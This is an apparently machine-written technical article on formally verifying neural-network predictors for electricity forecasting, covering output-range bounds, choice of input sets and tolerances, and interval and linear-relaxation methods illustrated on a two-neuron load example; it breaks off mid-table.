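# Formal Verification of Neural-Network Predictors in Energy Systems

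## The predictor and the three questions put to it

Formal verification of a neural network is a mathematical proof about what the trained network can output over a whole set of inputs. Testing, the usual alternative, runs the network on only a finite number of inputs. Electricity engineers use neural networks to predict quantities such as tomorrow's demand in megawatts, and a single very bad prediction can do harm that good average accuracy cannot make up for.

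A predictor is a trained neural network that outputs a number, unlike a classification network, which outputs a yes or a no. Predictors, also called regression networks, are widely used to forecast demand and to predict wind and solar output from the weather (IEEE Power & Energy Magazine, 2022). In state estimation, they infer many unknown voltages from a few measurements. The network in *Analytical Verification of Deep Neural Network Performance* (Azimian, Moshtagh and colleagues, 2023) estimates the voltages at every node of a 34-node distribution feeder from three sensors. Battery management systems can use a predictor to estimate a battery's charge, which no sensor reads directly, from voltage, current and temperature.

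Predictors also replace slow grid calculations such as AC optimal power flow, which finds the cheapest generator settings that respect the physics and limits of an alternating-current grid. Giraud, Nellikkath and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow*, trained neural networks to estimate its solution on test grids of 57 to 793 buses, the nodes where lines, loads and generators meet. The faster of their two designs ran 6,780 to 60,397 times as fast as the conventional solver. *Global Performance Guarantees for Neural Network Models of AC Power Flow* (2022) covers the simpler power-flow task, in which a neural network maps bus voltages to quantities such as the power entering the grid at each bus.

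### From inputs to a number

A regression network takes a list of numbers x, which for a load forecaster might be temperatures, the hour of the day and recent demand, and passes it through a series of layers. Each hidden layer forms weighted sums of the numbers it receives, adds a constant to each sum, and applies an activation function to the result. Most verification work assumes the activation function ReLU (rectified linear unit), ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which leaves a positive sum unchanged and turns a negative one into zero. The output layer forms one last weighted sum, with no activation. With K hidden layers, and in a lightly adapted version of the notation of Stiasny, Chevalier and colleagues (2022), in *Closing the Loop*, the whole computation is

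z(0) = x

z(k) = ReLU( W(k)·z(k−1) + b(k) ), for k = 1, …, K

f(x) = W(K+1)·z(K) + b(K+1)

Here each W is a matrix of weights and each b is a vector of constants. Training adjusts these numbers until f(x) is close to the recorded or simulated values. Verification begins after training, when f is a fixed function whose coefficients are all known.

The difficulty lies in the shape of f. Each ReLU is on when its sum is positive and off otherwise. *Output Range Analysis for Deep Neural Networks* (Dutta, Jha and colleagues, 2017) shows that the inputs sharing one on/off pattern fill a flat-sided region, on which the network is a linear function plus a constant. The graph of f is therefore a patchwork of flat pieces, joined without jumps. The number of pieces can be enormous. Three hidden layers of 100 neurons each, the size that Giraud and colleagues used for one of their two designs on the largest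 grids, allow 2³⁰⁰ patterns in principle, although no input produces most of them.

A network with two ReLUs is small enough to work by hand, and every method in the later sections can be tried on it. It is invented. It forecasts load in megawatts from two inputs, each between −1 and 1:

y = 100 + 10·ReLU(x1 + x2) + 10·ReLU(x1 − x2)

The input x1 is the temperature's departure from normal and x2 is recent load, both scaled so that −1 and 1 mark the ends of the range under study. The hidden layer has the weight rows (1, 1) and (1, −1) and no constants, and the output layer has the weights 10 and 10 and the constant 100. The network is not fitted to data or meant to behave realistically. For example, the second ReLU can raise the forecast when recent load falls. The results for three inputs follow.

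| x1 | x2 | x1 + x2 | x1 − x2 | Forecast y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 100 + 7 + 3 = 110 MW |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.7 | −0.3 | 100 + 7 + 0 = 107 MW |
| −0.5 | 0.2 | −0.3 | −0.7 | 100 + 0 + 0 = 100 MW |

Both ReLUs are on in the top row, one in the middle row and none in the bottom row, so the three inputs lie on three different linear pieces of the predictor. Near the bottom input, small changes in temperature or recent load do not change the forecast.

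### Why testing does not give a worst case

The table is a very small test set. Because one of its inputs yields 110 MW, the largest forecast over the whole square of inputs is at least 110 MW. The table does not show whether another input yields a higher forecast, such as 111 or 150 MW.

Adding points is of limited help. Stiasny and colleagues calculate that a model with 10 input features, each cut into 10 steps, needs 10 billion evaluations to cover the grid. A forecaster that reads the past 24 hourly loads would need 10²⁴, which would take about 30 billion years at a million evaluations a second, and the spaces between the grid points would still be unchecked. Random sampling needs far fewer evaluations but leaves large gaps. A sample of 5,000 points, the size of the test sets of Giraud and colleagues, has about a 95% chance of missing a region that holds one hundred-thousandth of the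 sampling probability.

A test score also depends on where the samples come from, since it describes only the data in the test set. Stiasny and colleagues point out that a model with an excellent score may do very badly when conditions in service differ from those data. IEEE Power & Energy Magazine describes the same problem in operators' terms, noting that a network may reach 99% accuracy on a test set that happens to leave out the critical cases.

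Tests can miss the worst case by a wide or a narrow margin. Venzke, Qu and colleagues (2020) give the clearest comparison in *Learning Optimal Power Flow*. They studied networks that predict solutions of DC optimal power flow, a linear simplification of the AC problem, on grids of up to 300 buses. The worst cases they found were up to ten times as large as the worst found by sampling. They solved every optimisation problem to the exact optimum, so the difference was a real property of the networks. Azimian and colleagues also found a verified maximum error above the test-set maximum at every node they show, but the gap was sometimes small. On a large real feeder, it was only 0.00006 to 0.00026 per unit (a fraction of the nominal voltage) at 188 of the 642 nodes on one phase, so the test maximum there was slightly too low.

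In the test set, the predictions of one of Giraud and colleagues' networks for the 118-bus grid stayed within every generator's active-power limit, but the proved upper bound on the violation was 6.06 per unit. A violation that large may not exist. Giraud and colleagues stopped the computation for this grid after 100 seconds, and they attribute the large bounds partly to that time limit and to loose approximations of the network. The true worst-case violation could be anywhere from zero to 6.06 per unit.

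### The three questions

Let the input set X be all inputs over which the engineer wants a guarantee, and let the acceptable range [a, b] run from the lowest to the highest output the user will tolerate. Verifying a predictor then reduces to three problems.

1. Find the largest and smallest outputs, M = max f(x) and m = min f(x), over all x in X. The interval from m to M is the output range.
2. Find the inputs responsible: an input in X at which f(x) = M, and another at which f(x) = m.
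3. For a given input x0 with an acceptable output, find the largest r such that a ≤ f(x) ≤ b for every x that differs from x0 by at most r in each coordinate.

The output range matters wherever a reserve, a limit or an alarm depends on the prediction. Load and renewable forecasts depend on weather forecasts, and *Function-Space Certification for Neural Operators* (2026) gives certified maximum regional temperatures for a pretrained global weather network with 572.5 million parameters. Each computation in that work took at most a few hours on a single graphics processor.

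An extreme value is of little help in repairing a model unless the engineer also has the input that produces it. The engineer can examine that input, ask whether such a day could occur, and run it through a conventional simulation. Some solution methods produce both at once. In the formulation of Venzke and colleagues, the solution includes the demand pattern that causes the largest violation.

The region around x0 comes from work on classification. In *Verification of Neural Network Behaviour*, which they describe as the first verification framework for power systems, Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis (2019) computed how far an operating point can move before the network's label changes from safe to unsafe, by minimising the distance to an input with a different label. A regression network has no label, and *Assessment of Neural Networks for Stream-Water-Temperature Prediction* (2021) observes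 that one cannot expect it to return exactly the same value for a slightly different input. One therefore looks for the nearest input whose output falls outside an acceptable range. For state estimation, Azimian and colleagues look for the smallest measurement disturbance that produces a given error in a voltage estimate. On the 34-node feeder, an error of 1% required a disturbance of at least 0.82% at the most sensitive node, compared with the 0.05% they allowed for the sensors. *LEVIS* (2024) instead searches for large input regions in which the output provably meets its specification, and tests the method on a power-flow regression network.

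All three problems concern only f, so solving them does not show whether its predictions are accurate. A predictor that returned 100 MW for every input would be worthless as a forecaster, but it would have the narrowest possible output range and, if 100 MW were acceptable, an unlimited r. Assessing accuracy requires comparing f with something outside the network, such as a physical model. The problem is then to maximise the difference between the two, which gives the worst-case error.

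### The bracket around the worst case

Proving even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete, as Dutta and colleagues note, and every known exact method can take time that grows exponentially with the size of the network. Much of the practical work therefore computes lower and upper bounds on the answer.

One side comes from search. Suppose that somebody has tried many inputs, by random sampling or by following the slope of f uphill, and that q gave the highest output. Then M is at least f(q), however poor the search was. The other side comes from proof. A method is sound if the network never exceeds the bounds that the method proves for it, so an upper bound U from a sound method satisfies M ≤ U, however crude the method was. With p as the input that gave the lowest output so far, and L as a proved lower bound, the full bracket reads

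L ≤ m ≤ f(p) ≤ f(q) ≤ M ≤ U

Better search raises f(q), better proof lowers U, and the distance between them measures what remains unknown about the maximum.

The algorithm of Dutta and colleagues searches from a starting input until local moves no longer increase the output, at some value u. It then checks whether any input in X reaches u + δ, where δ is a preset tolerance. If such an input exists, the search resumes from there. If the check proves that none exists, the algorithm stops and returns u + δ as its upper bound. The true maximum lies between u and u + δ, because the search has already found an input with output u. An ordinary optimisation solver that runs out of time can leave a wider gap between its bounds, but Venzke and colleagues explain that both remain valid: its current bound is an upper bound on the worst case, and the best solution it has found gives a lower bound.

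Both ends of the interval need justification, though. Giraud and colleagues narrow their interval by repeated halving, and when the verifier times out on a threshold, they raise the lower end to that threshold anyway. The upper end remains proved, but the lower end is then unproved because the verifier has found no input that attains it.

Many sound methods obtain U from a relaxation, a simpler set that contains every true behaviour of the network and some impossible ones. The maximum over this larger set is easier to compute and is never lower than the true maximum. If f(q) exceeds the acceptable limit b, the predictor fails. If U is at most b, no input in X can push the output above b. If b lies between f(q) and U, the method can't decide, and *FAME* (2026) labels this outcome "don't know". *GPU-Accelerated Verification of Machine Learning Models for Power Systems* (2023) defines a complete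 method as one that settles every such question given enough time. It argues for complete methods on the grounds that the grid is safety-critical infrastructure, so verification tools must be strong enough to prove whatever standard a regulator sets. That argument is persuasive when the margin is thin, but when a loose U is already within the limit, the relaxation gives an equally valid proof with less computation.

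Soundness depends on the software as well as the mathematics. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) notes that some verification methods rely on optimisation solvers whose heuristics may break soundness.

A witness is a concrete input that attains an extreme output or breaks a stated property. Anyone can run the network on it to confirm the output, without trusting the tool that found it. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes how the yearly competition uses witnesses to settle disagreements between tools. When one tool reports a property as proved and another reports it as violated, the second must supply a witness, and the organisers recompute the network's output from that input.

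For the radius r, the bounds are reversed, so a witness gives an upper bound and a proof gives a lower one. If an input at distance d from x0 produces an output outside the acceptable range, then r is at most d. If a sound proof shows that every input within distance c of x0 produces an acceptable output, then r is at least c, and c is called a certified radius. An engineer may rely on the region within the certified radius, which further proof can enlarge but further search cannot, since search can only lower the upper bound on r.

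## Choosing the input set and the acceptable range

An engineer has to choose the input set X and the acceptable range [a, b], because no solver can supply them. A correct proof can be useless if X is badly chosen. If X is too small, the proof may not cover the worst real day. An X that is too large may include inputs that could never occur, and the engineer may reject a good predictor because it fails on one of them.

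### The whole domain or a neighbourhood

The widest input set is the whole operating domain, meaning every input the predictor could receive in service. Engineers usually scale each feature to run from 0 to 1 before training, so Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis write this domain as 0 ≤ x ≤ 1. For a generator's output, 0 and 1 are the machine's physical limits, so no valid input lies outside them. Temperature has no such limits. If 0 and 1 stand for the coldest and hottest hours in the training data, temperatures in a record heatwave scale to values above 1, and a proof over 0 ≤ x ≤ 1 does not cover them. Covering such heatwaves requires extending the temperature range beyond the training data.

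The narrower choice is a neighbourhood of one input x0, such as tomorrow's weather forecast together with today's loads. Xu and Teng (2023), in *Availability Adversarial Attack and Countermeasures for Deep Learning-based Load Forecasting*, use such neighbourhoods to compute the highest and lowest forecast that a small network could give for an hour if each weather feature moved by up to a fixed amount. They used four years of hourly load data from a metropolitan area. One can also solve for the size of the neighbourhood, which leads to the certified radius.

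A proof over the whole input domain has to be done only once, but its acceptable range must be wide enough for both summer nights and winter evenings. A proof around a single input can use a narrow range, but it covers only the neighbourhood of that input, so the engineer must repeat it for each new forecast. Proofs for a sample of past days give no guarantee for the next day.

### Units, percentages and norms

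Networks work in scaled units, whereas engineers know the errors of their inputs in degrees, metres per second or megawatts. With the usual scaling from 0 to 1, a temperature T becomes

s = (T − Tmin) / (Tmax − Tmin)

and a temperature error ΔT becomes

Δs = ΔT / (Tmax − Tmin)

Suppose the training temperatures run from −10 °C to 35 °C, a span of 45 °C. A forecast of 18 °C scales to 28/45 = 0.622, and an error of 2 °C scales to 2/45 = 0.044. The input set for this feature then runs from 0.578 to 0.667, or 16 °C to 20 °C. Xu and Teng consider limits above 0.2 unrealistic for their scaled features, but in this example even a limit of 0.2 allows an error of 9 °C, which is very large for a day-ahead forecast.

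Some models instead standardise their inputs by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation σ. A temperature error of ΔT then becomes Δz = ΔT/σ. Heinrich, Scholz and colleagues (2023), in *Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Wind Power Forecasts*, limit changes in standardised wind speed to 0.15 and equate this with about 0.5 m/s, which implies a standard deviation of about 3.3 m/s. Temperature limits in American studies also need converting from Fahrenheit. A difference of 1 °F is 0.56 °C, because the offset of 32 cancels when one temperature is subtracted from another.

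Percentage limits suit quantities with a true zero, such as load or voltage, and manufacturers often state a meter's accuracy for these as a percentage of the reading. They do not suit temperatures in Celsius or Fahrenheit, because the error they allow depends on the scale. At 20 °C, a 10% limit allows an error of 2 °C, but if the same temperature is recorded as 68 °F, the limit allows 6.8 °F, or 3.8 °C. At 0 °C, a percentage limit in Celsius allows no error.

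With several features, the engineer also has to decide how their errors combine. Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis mostly use the ∞-norm, which limits the largest change in any one feature:

|x_i − x0_i| ≤ ε for every feature i

The resulting set is a box with linear constraints, which suits the exact solvers. However, a single ε lets every feature vary by the same fraction of its range. In *Exploiting Vulnerabilities of Load Forecasting Through Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Tan and Zhang, 2019), Swiss national load lay between 6,500 and 9,500 MW. The ε of 0.044 that corresponded to 2 °C corresponds to 133 MW on that range, far more than the error one would expect from a load meter. Replacing ε with a separate limit d_i for each feature solves this problem, and the set is still a box and no harder to verify.

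The two-input example shows the same effect. Suppose x1 values of −1 and 1 mean temperatures 10 °C below and above normal, and x2 values of −1 and 1 mean recent loads of 80 and 120 MW. One scaled unit is then 10 °C for x1 and 20 MW for x2, so errors of 2 °C and 2 MW become limits of 0.2 and 0.1.

A box may still be a poor match for the errors expected in the inputs. *Vulnerabilities of Power System Operations to Load Forecasting Data Injection Attacks* (Chen, Tan and colleagues, 2019), a follow-up on standard test grids, lists three ways to limit changes in temperature inputs: by the number of changed entries, by their average deviation, or by their largest deviation, which defines a box. For a forecaster that reads 24 hourly temperatures, a largest deviation of 2 °C allows every hour to be 2 °C too warm at once, as could happen if a warm front arrived early. An average deviation of 2 °C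 allows one hour to be wrong by 48 °C if the other 23 are right, so it is of little use unless each hour's deviation is also limited. A limit on the number of entries suits faulty sensors, where most readings are correct and a few may be badly wrong.

Missing readings require another kind of input set. In Xu and Teng's second test, any of six weather features could be missing, and the operator filled the gap with zero or with the feature's average. Each hour has only 2⁶ = 64 possible inputs. Xu and Teng find the worst one by optimisation, but the set is small enough to run the network on all 64. The forecasts changed little more when more than three features could be missing.

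### Inputs that cannot occur

A box lets each feature vary independently, but real features depend on one another. Xu and Teng's forecaster, for example, receives the month, date and time as pairs of sines and cosines, a common encoding that places 11 p.m. next to midnight. Hour h becomes the point (sin(2πh/24), cos(2πh/24)) on the unit circle. A box from −1 to 1 in each coordinate also contains the point (1, 1), which corresponds to no time of day because a sine of 1 means 6 a.m. and a cosine of 1 means midnight.

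Linear constraints can cut off the corners of this box, but they cannot remove its centre. The centre, (0, 0), lies halfway between midnight at (0, 1) and noon at (0, −1), and any set defined by linear inequalities that contains two points also contains every point between them. Fixing the hour and verifying each hour separately avoids this problem. Xu and Teng hold all their calendar features fixed, on the grounds that an operator can easily check them.

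Chen and colleagues' Swiss forecasters instead use one indicator input for each day of the week, equal to 1 on that day and 0 otherwise. A box over these inputs contains a day that is both Monday and Sunday. Requiring the indicators to add up to 1 excludes this case, but a day that is half Monday and half Sunday remains unless the solver also restricts each indicator to 0 or 1.

Linear constraints work better on past loads. If a forecaster reads the previous 24 hourly loads, each between 6,500 and 9,500 MW, the box contains a day on which demand jumps by 3,000 MW every hour, up and down in turn. Suppose that the load never changes by more than R megawatts in an hour. The engineer can then add

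−R ≤ L(t) − L(t−1) ≤ R

for each of the 23 pairs of neighbouring hours. These 46 inequalities exclude the sawtooth and keep every day that respects the limit.

Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis show what can happen without such constraints. They trained two networks to classify operating points of a 9-bus grid as secure or insecure, one with all its weights and one with 80% of them set to zero. The inputs were the outputs of two generators, one variable load, and a wind farm of up to 300 MW. They then searched for the largest wind infeed at which each network still classified some operating point as secure. The true maximum, found by solving the security problem directly, is 92.5% of the wind farm's capacity, or 277.5 MW. The searches returned 97.4% for the full network and 99.12% for the sparse one, about 15 and 20 MW too high.

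Both solutions had set generation and load to zero and raised only the wind. The grid has a third generator, which is not an input because its output follows from the others: it makes up the difference between demand and supply. In these solutions, it would have had to absorb the wind power, which its limits do not allow. Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis therefore added the grid's power balance as a constraint on the inputs:

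PG1min ≤ PL1 + PL2 + PL3 − PG2 − PG3 − PW1 ≤ PG1max

Here PG1 is the output of the third generator, PG2 and PG3 are the outputs of the other two, PW1 is the output of the wind farm, and the three PL terms are the loads. This addition alone lowered the answers to 90.3% and 89.0%. The remaining differences from 92.5% are network error, which is conservative in both cases.

The same power-balance constraint helped on a 162-bus grid with a fixed load. The test there computed how far the inputs could move from zero generation before the sparse network classed a point as safe. Adding the constraint raised the computed distance from 59.4% to 65.2% of the input range, and the true value is 66.2%. In another test on the 9-bus grid, which started from minimum generation and load, the constraint changed nothing, because a constraint tightens a result only if it excludes the inputs that determine that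 result.

The two-input example illustrates this. If the input set covers only normal and colder days, so that x1 runs from −1 to 0 and x2 from −1 to 1, the highest forecast is 110 MW. It occurs at (0, 1) and (0, −1), where a normal temperature coincides with an extreme recent load. If x1 and x2 also never differ by more than 0.5 in practice, then for x1 ≤ 0 neither ReLU can exceed 0.5 and they cannot both be on, so the highest forecast falls to 105 MW. On the full square, the same constraint does not lower the maximum of 120 MW. It excludes the input (1, −1), but (1, 1) also gives 120 MW and satisfies the constraint.

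Every constraint also narrows the guarantee, because the proof no longer covers the excluded inputs. This does not weaken the guarantee in practice if every real input satisfies the constraint, as is the case for the power balance. A ramp limit taken from past records is less reliable, because a blackout can violate it.

The choice of input set also depends on whether the guarantee is meant for real conditions or for bad data, because faulty or falsified readings need not obey the physics that real weather does. *Forecasting Fails* (2025), a study of attacks on weather prediction models, reports temperature shifts produced while the wind and surface-pressure fields stayed unchanged. A constraint that tied temperature to pressure would exclude these inputs. The weather forecast may also be wrong in a way that looks consistent. *Adversarial Observations in Weather Forecasting* (2025) describes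 altered observations that change the wind, temperature and precipitation forecasts of an AI weather model. For protection against corrupted data, the plain box is often the better set, except for features that the operator can check independently.

### How large an input error matters

Several groups have measured how far forecasts move when somebody falsifies their inputs. Their results come from searches, so each is a lower bound on the damage that changes of the same size can do. The earliest result comes from *Is Machine Learning in Power Systems Vulnerable?* (Chen, Tan and Deka, 2018), which used a simulated 12-storey office building in Seattle. All four results in the table predate 2025.

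| Forecast | Source | Change in the inputs | Error before | Error after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy use of an office building | Chen and colleagues, 2018 | On average 1.07% in temperature and 6.94% in occupancy | 5.29% | 31.55% |
| Swiss national load, three networks | Chen and colleagues, 2019 | Up to 4 °F (2.2 °C) | 1.51–1.68% | 9.04–13.09% |
| Single wind farms | Heinrich and colleagues, 2023 | Up to about 0.5 m/s in wind speed | 12.90% | 15.30% |
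| Wind power for all of Germany | Heinrich and colleagues, 2023 | Up to about 0.5 m/s in wind speed | 5.24% | 46.18% |

The load errors are mean absolute percentage errors. The wind errors are root-mean-square errors as a percentage of installed capacity, so the load rows are not comparable with the wind rows.

In the Swiss study, a temperature change of 1 °F (0.56 °C) moved the forecast by more than 500 MW at some hours, which is over 5% of the peak load. A change of 5 °F moved it by more than 1,200 MW. An input limit of one or two degrees is therefore a demanding test for this type of load forecaster, although it looks small compared with ordinary weather uncertainty.

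Heinrich and colleagues used the steepest part of the power curve of a common turbine, the Enercon E-115, to calculate that a 0.5 m/s change in wind speed should never shift its output by more than 10% of rated power. Within that limit, the national forecast's error could have risen from 5.24% to at most about 15%. It rose to 46.18%, so turbine physics cannot explain the network's response. The single-farm model stayed well within the limit on average, even though its ordinary error was more than twice the national model's, so good accuracy did not indicate stability here.

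The size of the input set probably explains part of the difference. Each single-farm forecast uses eight hourly wind speeds, whereas the national model reads five hourly maps of 100 by 85 points, or 42,500 wind speeds. A box lets each speed vary by up to 0.5 m/s independently of its neighbours, so it includes patchy wind fields that weather would not produce. Random noise of the same size hardly affected either model, leaving errors of 13.01% and 5.22%. Accidental errors are therefore much less likely than deliberate ones to produce the worst case, but a guarantee over the box has to cover both.

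More recent work instead counts how many input entries are changed. Chao, Ma and Zhang (2025), in *Cyber Resilience Assessment of Unbalanced Distribution System Restoration under Sparse Load Forecasting Attacks*, fed falsified load forecasts into plans for restoring a 123-bus test feeder after a blackout. The forecasting models took 72 hours of past data as input. In one of the feeder's four microgrids, changing four weather entries made the plan fail at its second stage and left 81% of the load without power. In another, it took eight changed entries to make the plan fail, and only 1.2% of the load was lost. In a third, the plan remained feasible throughout. The same kind of input error can be harmless or serious depending on what the forecast is used for, so the acceptable range has to be based on the grid rather than the neural network.

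### Setting the acceptable range

Reserves give the most direct limit for a load forecast. Chen and colleagues simulated a day-ahead schedule with a spinning reserve, meaning spare capacity on generators already running, of 3% of the forecast demand. If the actual load is 8,000 MW, a forecast F leaves enough capacity only if 1.03·F is at least 8,000 MW, so F must be at least 7,767 MW. The schedule can therefore absorb an under-forecast of 233 MW. The forecaster's ordinary error averages 1.5%, or 120 MW, which leaves 113 MW for errors in the inputs. On a bad day the ordinary error may use up the whole reserve, so a careful engineer would subtract a high percentile of past errors instead of the average.

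An over-forecast leads the operator to start generators that nobody needs, which makes the system cost more to run. In the Swiss simulations, the extra cost on some days reached four to five times the normal hourly cost of about $72,000. When Chen and colleagues instead lowered the forecasts, with temperature changes of up to 4 °F, the operator had to cut off some customers on 19 to 22 of 70 days, depending on the method. On 60 to 63 days, the scheduled generators could not follow the rise and fall of demand. The lower limit a should therefore usually be closer to the expected load than the upper limit b. For wind and solar forecasts, the upper limit should usually be the closer one, because over-forecasting generation leaves the grid short of power.

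Equipment limits can be much tighter than those set by reserves. In one stage of the restoration plans that Chao and colleagues tested, the inverters could not balance the difference between a load of 2,822 kW and one of 2,844 kW, which is less than 1%. One stage earlier, the same microgrid had balanced a deviation of 21 kW, because the limit on how fast the inverters could change their output did not yet apply. A single tolerance for the whole plan would have been too loose for one stage or too strict for the other.

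A tolerance should also be no finer than the meter can measure. If a meter is accurate to 0.5%, nobody can tell whether a forecast of 100 MW was wrong by 0.3 MW. For accuracy requirements, the predictor's ordinary error sets a higher minimum. *UniWind* (2026) describes a day-ahead wind forecaster tested on 24 wind farms in China and the United Kingdom, with average absolute errors between 9.96% and 15.93% of rated power, depending on the region. A requirement that such a forecast stay within 5% of actual output would fail on ordinary days, even with undisturbed inputs. One can still require that the forecast move by less than 5% when the inputs change slightly, because that requirement concerns stability, not accuracy.

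At the other extreme, an acceptable range can be too wide to test anything. *UniWind* limits its forecasts to between zero and the wind farm's rated capacity as part of the calculation, so proving that the output stays in that range would add nothing.

Whether a predictor passes can depend on the choice of limits, even when its output range is known exactly. At x1 = 0.5 and x2 = 0.2, the two-input example forecasts 110 MW. With the limits of 2 °C and 2 MW from above, x1 runs from 0.3 to 0.7 and x2 from 0.1 to 0.3. Neither ReLU input is negative anywhere in this box, so y = 100 + 20·x1, and the forecast runs from 106 to 114 MW. A tolerance of ±5 MW gives an acceptable range of 105 to 115 MW, and the predictor passes. If the reserve covers an under-forecast of only 3 MW, the acceptable range becomes 107 to 115 MW, and the predictor fails because its forecast at the input (0.3, 0.2) is 106 MW.

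## Fast guaranteed bounds by intervals and linear relaxations

Once the input set and the acceptable range are fixed, the engineer needs a proved lower bound L and upper bound U on the forecast. Two kinds of method compute these bounds quickly. Interval propagation passes ranges of values through the network instead of single values. Linear relaxation bounds the network's output between two linear functions of its inputs. Both methods are sound, but the range they return can be wider than the true one.

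### Passing intervals through the layers

Interval bound propagation describes the range of each number in the network by its centre μ and its radius r, which is half the range's width (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018, *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*). At the input, the centre is x0 and the radii are the limits d_i of the box.

The centre passes through an affine layer, meaning the weighted sums and constants, like any ordinary input. A weight of −5 stretches a range as much as a weight of 5, so the radius depends only on the sizes of the weights:

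μ′ = W·μ + b

r′ = |W|·r

Here |W| is W with every entry replaced by its absolute value. Each sum lies between μ′ − r′ and μ′ + r′. For a single affine layer and a box of inputs, these limits are exact, because a sum reaches its maximum when every input with a positive weight is at its upper end and every input with a negative weight is at its lower end.

The ReLU is simpler still because its output never falls when its input rises, so a range from l to u becomes a range from max(0, l) to max(0, u). The same is true of the sigmoid and tanh functions, so their output ranges come from applying the function to l and u. The next layer starts from the centre and radius of the new range.

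In the two-input example, both inputs have centre 0 and radius 1. The sums x1 + x2 and x1 − x2 each have centre 0 and radius 1 + 1 = 2, so they range from −2 to 2, and their ReLU outputs range from 0 to 2. The forecast therefore lies between 100 + 0 + 0 = 100 MW and 100 + 20 + 20 = 140 MW.

The lower bound is exact, since the input (−0.5, 0.2) gives 100 MW, but the upper bound of 140 MW is loose. A forecast of 140 MW would need both ReLUs to output 2, so x1 + x2 and x1 − x2 would both equal 2. Adding the two equations gives x1 = 2, which is outside the input set. Interval propagation does not account for this conflict because it bounds each ReLU separately, even though both depend on the same x1 and x2.

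Interval bounds are also too wide on the small box from the previous section, where x1 runs from 0.3 to 0.7 and x2 from 0.1 to 0.3. The forecast on this box equals 100 + 20·x1, so it runs from 106 to 114 MW, but intervals give 104 to 116 MW. A rise in x2 increases the first ReLU's output and reduces the second's by the same amount. These effects cancel in the forecast, but the interval calculation adds both to the width of the bounds.

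*Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (Mao, Müller and colleagues, 2023) expresses this loss as a difference between two matrix products. For a network with no activation functions, the true radius of the output is |W(2)·W(1)|·r, and the interval radius is |W(2)|·|W(1)|·r. Both ReLUs stay on in the small box, so the formulas apply to the example. There, |W(2)·W(1)| is (20, 0) and |W(2)|·|W(1)| is (20, 20). With input radii of 0.2 and 0.1, the true radius is 4 MW and the interval radius is 6 MW.

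### A line above and a line below each ReLU

Linear relaxation tracks these cancellations by carrying formulas through the network instead of ranges. The only obstacle is the ReLU, which is not linear. Suppose the sum z that enters a ReLU, called its pre-activation, lies between l and u over the input set. If l is at least 0, the ReLU outputs z over the whole set, and if u is at most 0, it outputs 0, so in both cases the output is already linear in z.

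The remaining case, with l below 0 and u above 0, is called unstable. The graph of the ReLU then runs flat from (l, 0) to the origin and rises from there to (u, u). A straight line through the two end points has slope u/(u − l), and it lies above the bent graph everywhere between them:

ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

No straight upper bound can be lower, because any such bound must be at least 0 at l and at least u at u. From below, any line through the origin with a slope a between 0 and 1 will do:

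ReLU(z) ≥ a·z

For positive z, the line gives at most z. For negative z, it gives zero or less.

Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*, turn these lines into bounds on a whole network with a method they named CROWN. It works backwards from the output. To obtain an upper bound:

1. Write the output as a weighted sum of the ReLU outputs in the last hidden layer.
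2. Replace each ReLU output by its upper line if its weight is positive, and by its lower line if its weight is negative.
3. Replace each pre-activation by its own weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, and collect terms.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until only the inputs remain.

The result is a linear function c·x + k that lies above the network's output everywhere in the input set. On a box with centre x0 and limits d_i, its maximum is

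U = c·x0 + k + Σ |c_i|·d_i

The method computes a lower bound in the same way, with the two lines exchanged in step 2. Both bounds first require the limits l and u of each ReLU. The interval formula gives these limits exactly in the first hidden layer. For a ReLU in a deeper layer, the method treats the pre-activation as the network's output and substitutes backwards from there. MathWorks' *Verify Local Robustness of ACAS Xu Neural Networks* describes DeepPoly, published in 2019, as an equivalent method.

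In the two-input example, each pre-activation runs from −2 to 2, so the upper line is 2(z + 2)/4 = z/2 + 1. Both output weights are positive, so both ReLUs take their upper lines:

y ≤ 100 + 10·((x1 + x2)/2 + 1) + 10·((x1 − x2)/2 + 1) = 120 + 10·x1

The x2 terms cancel, and the bound reaches its maximum of 130 MW at x1 = 1. This is 10 MW below the interval bound but still loose. At the input (1, 1), the second ReLU receives 0 and outputs 0, but its upper line gives 1. The same happens to the first ReLU at (1, −1). The substitution accounts for the inputs shared by the two pre-activations, but each line must bound its own ReLU over the full range from −2 to 2, regardless of the other ReLU's value. Neither line can be lowered, so improving on 130 MW requires a method that bounds the two ReLUs together or divides the input set.

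CROWN also handles other activation functions, as long as each can be bounded by a line above and a line below. For the sigmoid and tanh, Zhang and colleagues use tangents and chords as these lines, and the computation takes about 20% longer than for ReLUs.

### Choosing the lower slope

The bounds l and u fix the upper line but leave the slope a of the lower line free. Zhang and colleagues set a to 1 when u is at least as large as |l| and to 0 otherwise, which minimizes the area between the lower line and the ReLU. An older method, Fast-Lin, gives both lines the same slope. On image classifiers, their adaptive rule increased the certified radius by up to 26% compared with Fast-Lin.

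The smallest area does not always give the best bound on the output. With slopes a1 and a2 in the two-input example, the lower bound on the forecast is

y ≥ 100 + 10·a1·(x1 + x2) + 10·a2·(x1 − x2)

and its minimum over the square works out as 100 − 20·max(a1, a2). Since u equals |l| here, the adaptive rule chooses slopes of 1 and gives a lower bound of 80 MW. That is worse than the 100 MW from plain intervals. An engineer who has computed both may keep the better one, because both are proved.

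Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Fast and Complete*, replace the fixed rule by optimisation, in a method now known as α-CROWN. It treats every lower slope α as an adjustable number, computes how the final bound responds to each one, and moves the slopes in the direction that improves the bound, much as training adjusts weights. For the lower bound, the problem is

L = max over α of ( min over x in X of the lower linear function )

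and for the upper bound, maximum and minimum change places. Every slope between 0 and 1 gives a valid line, so the optimiser can stop at any moment and the current bound is still a proof. In the example, the best slopes are both 0, which restores the lower bound of 100 MW. The upper bound stays at 130 MW, because positive output weights use only the upper lines.

| Method | Full square | Small box |
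|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 100 to 140 MW | 104 to 116 MW |
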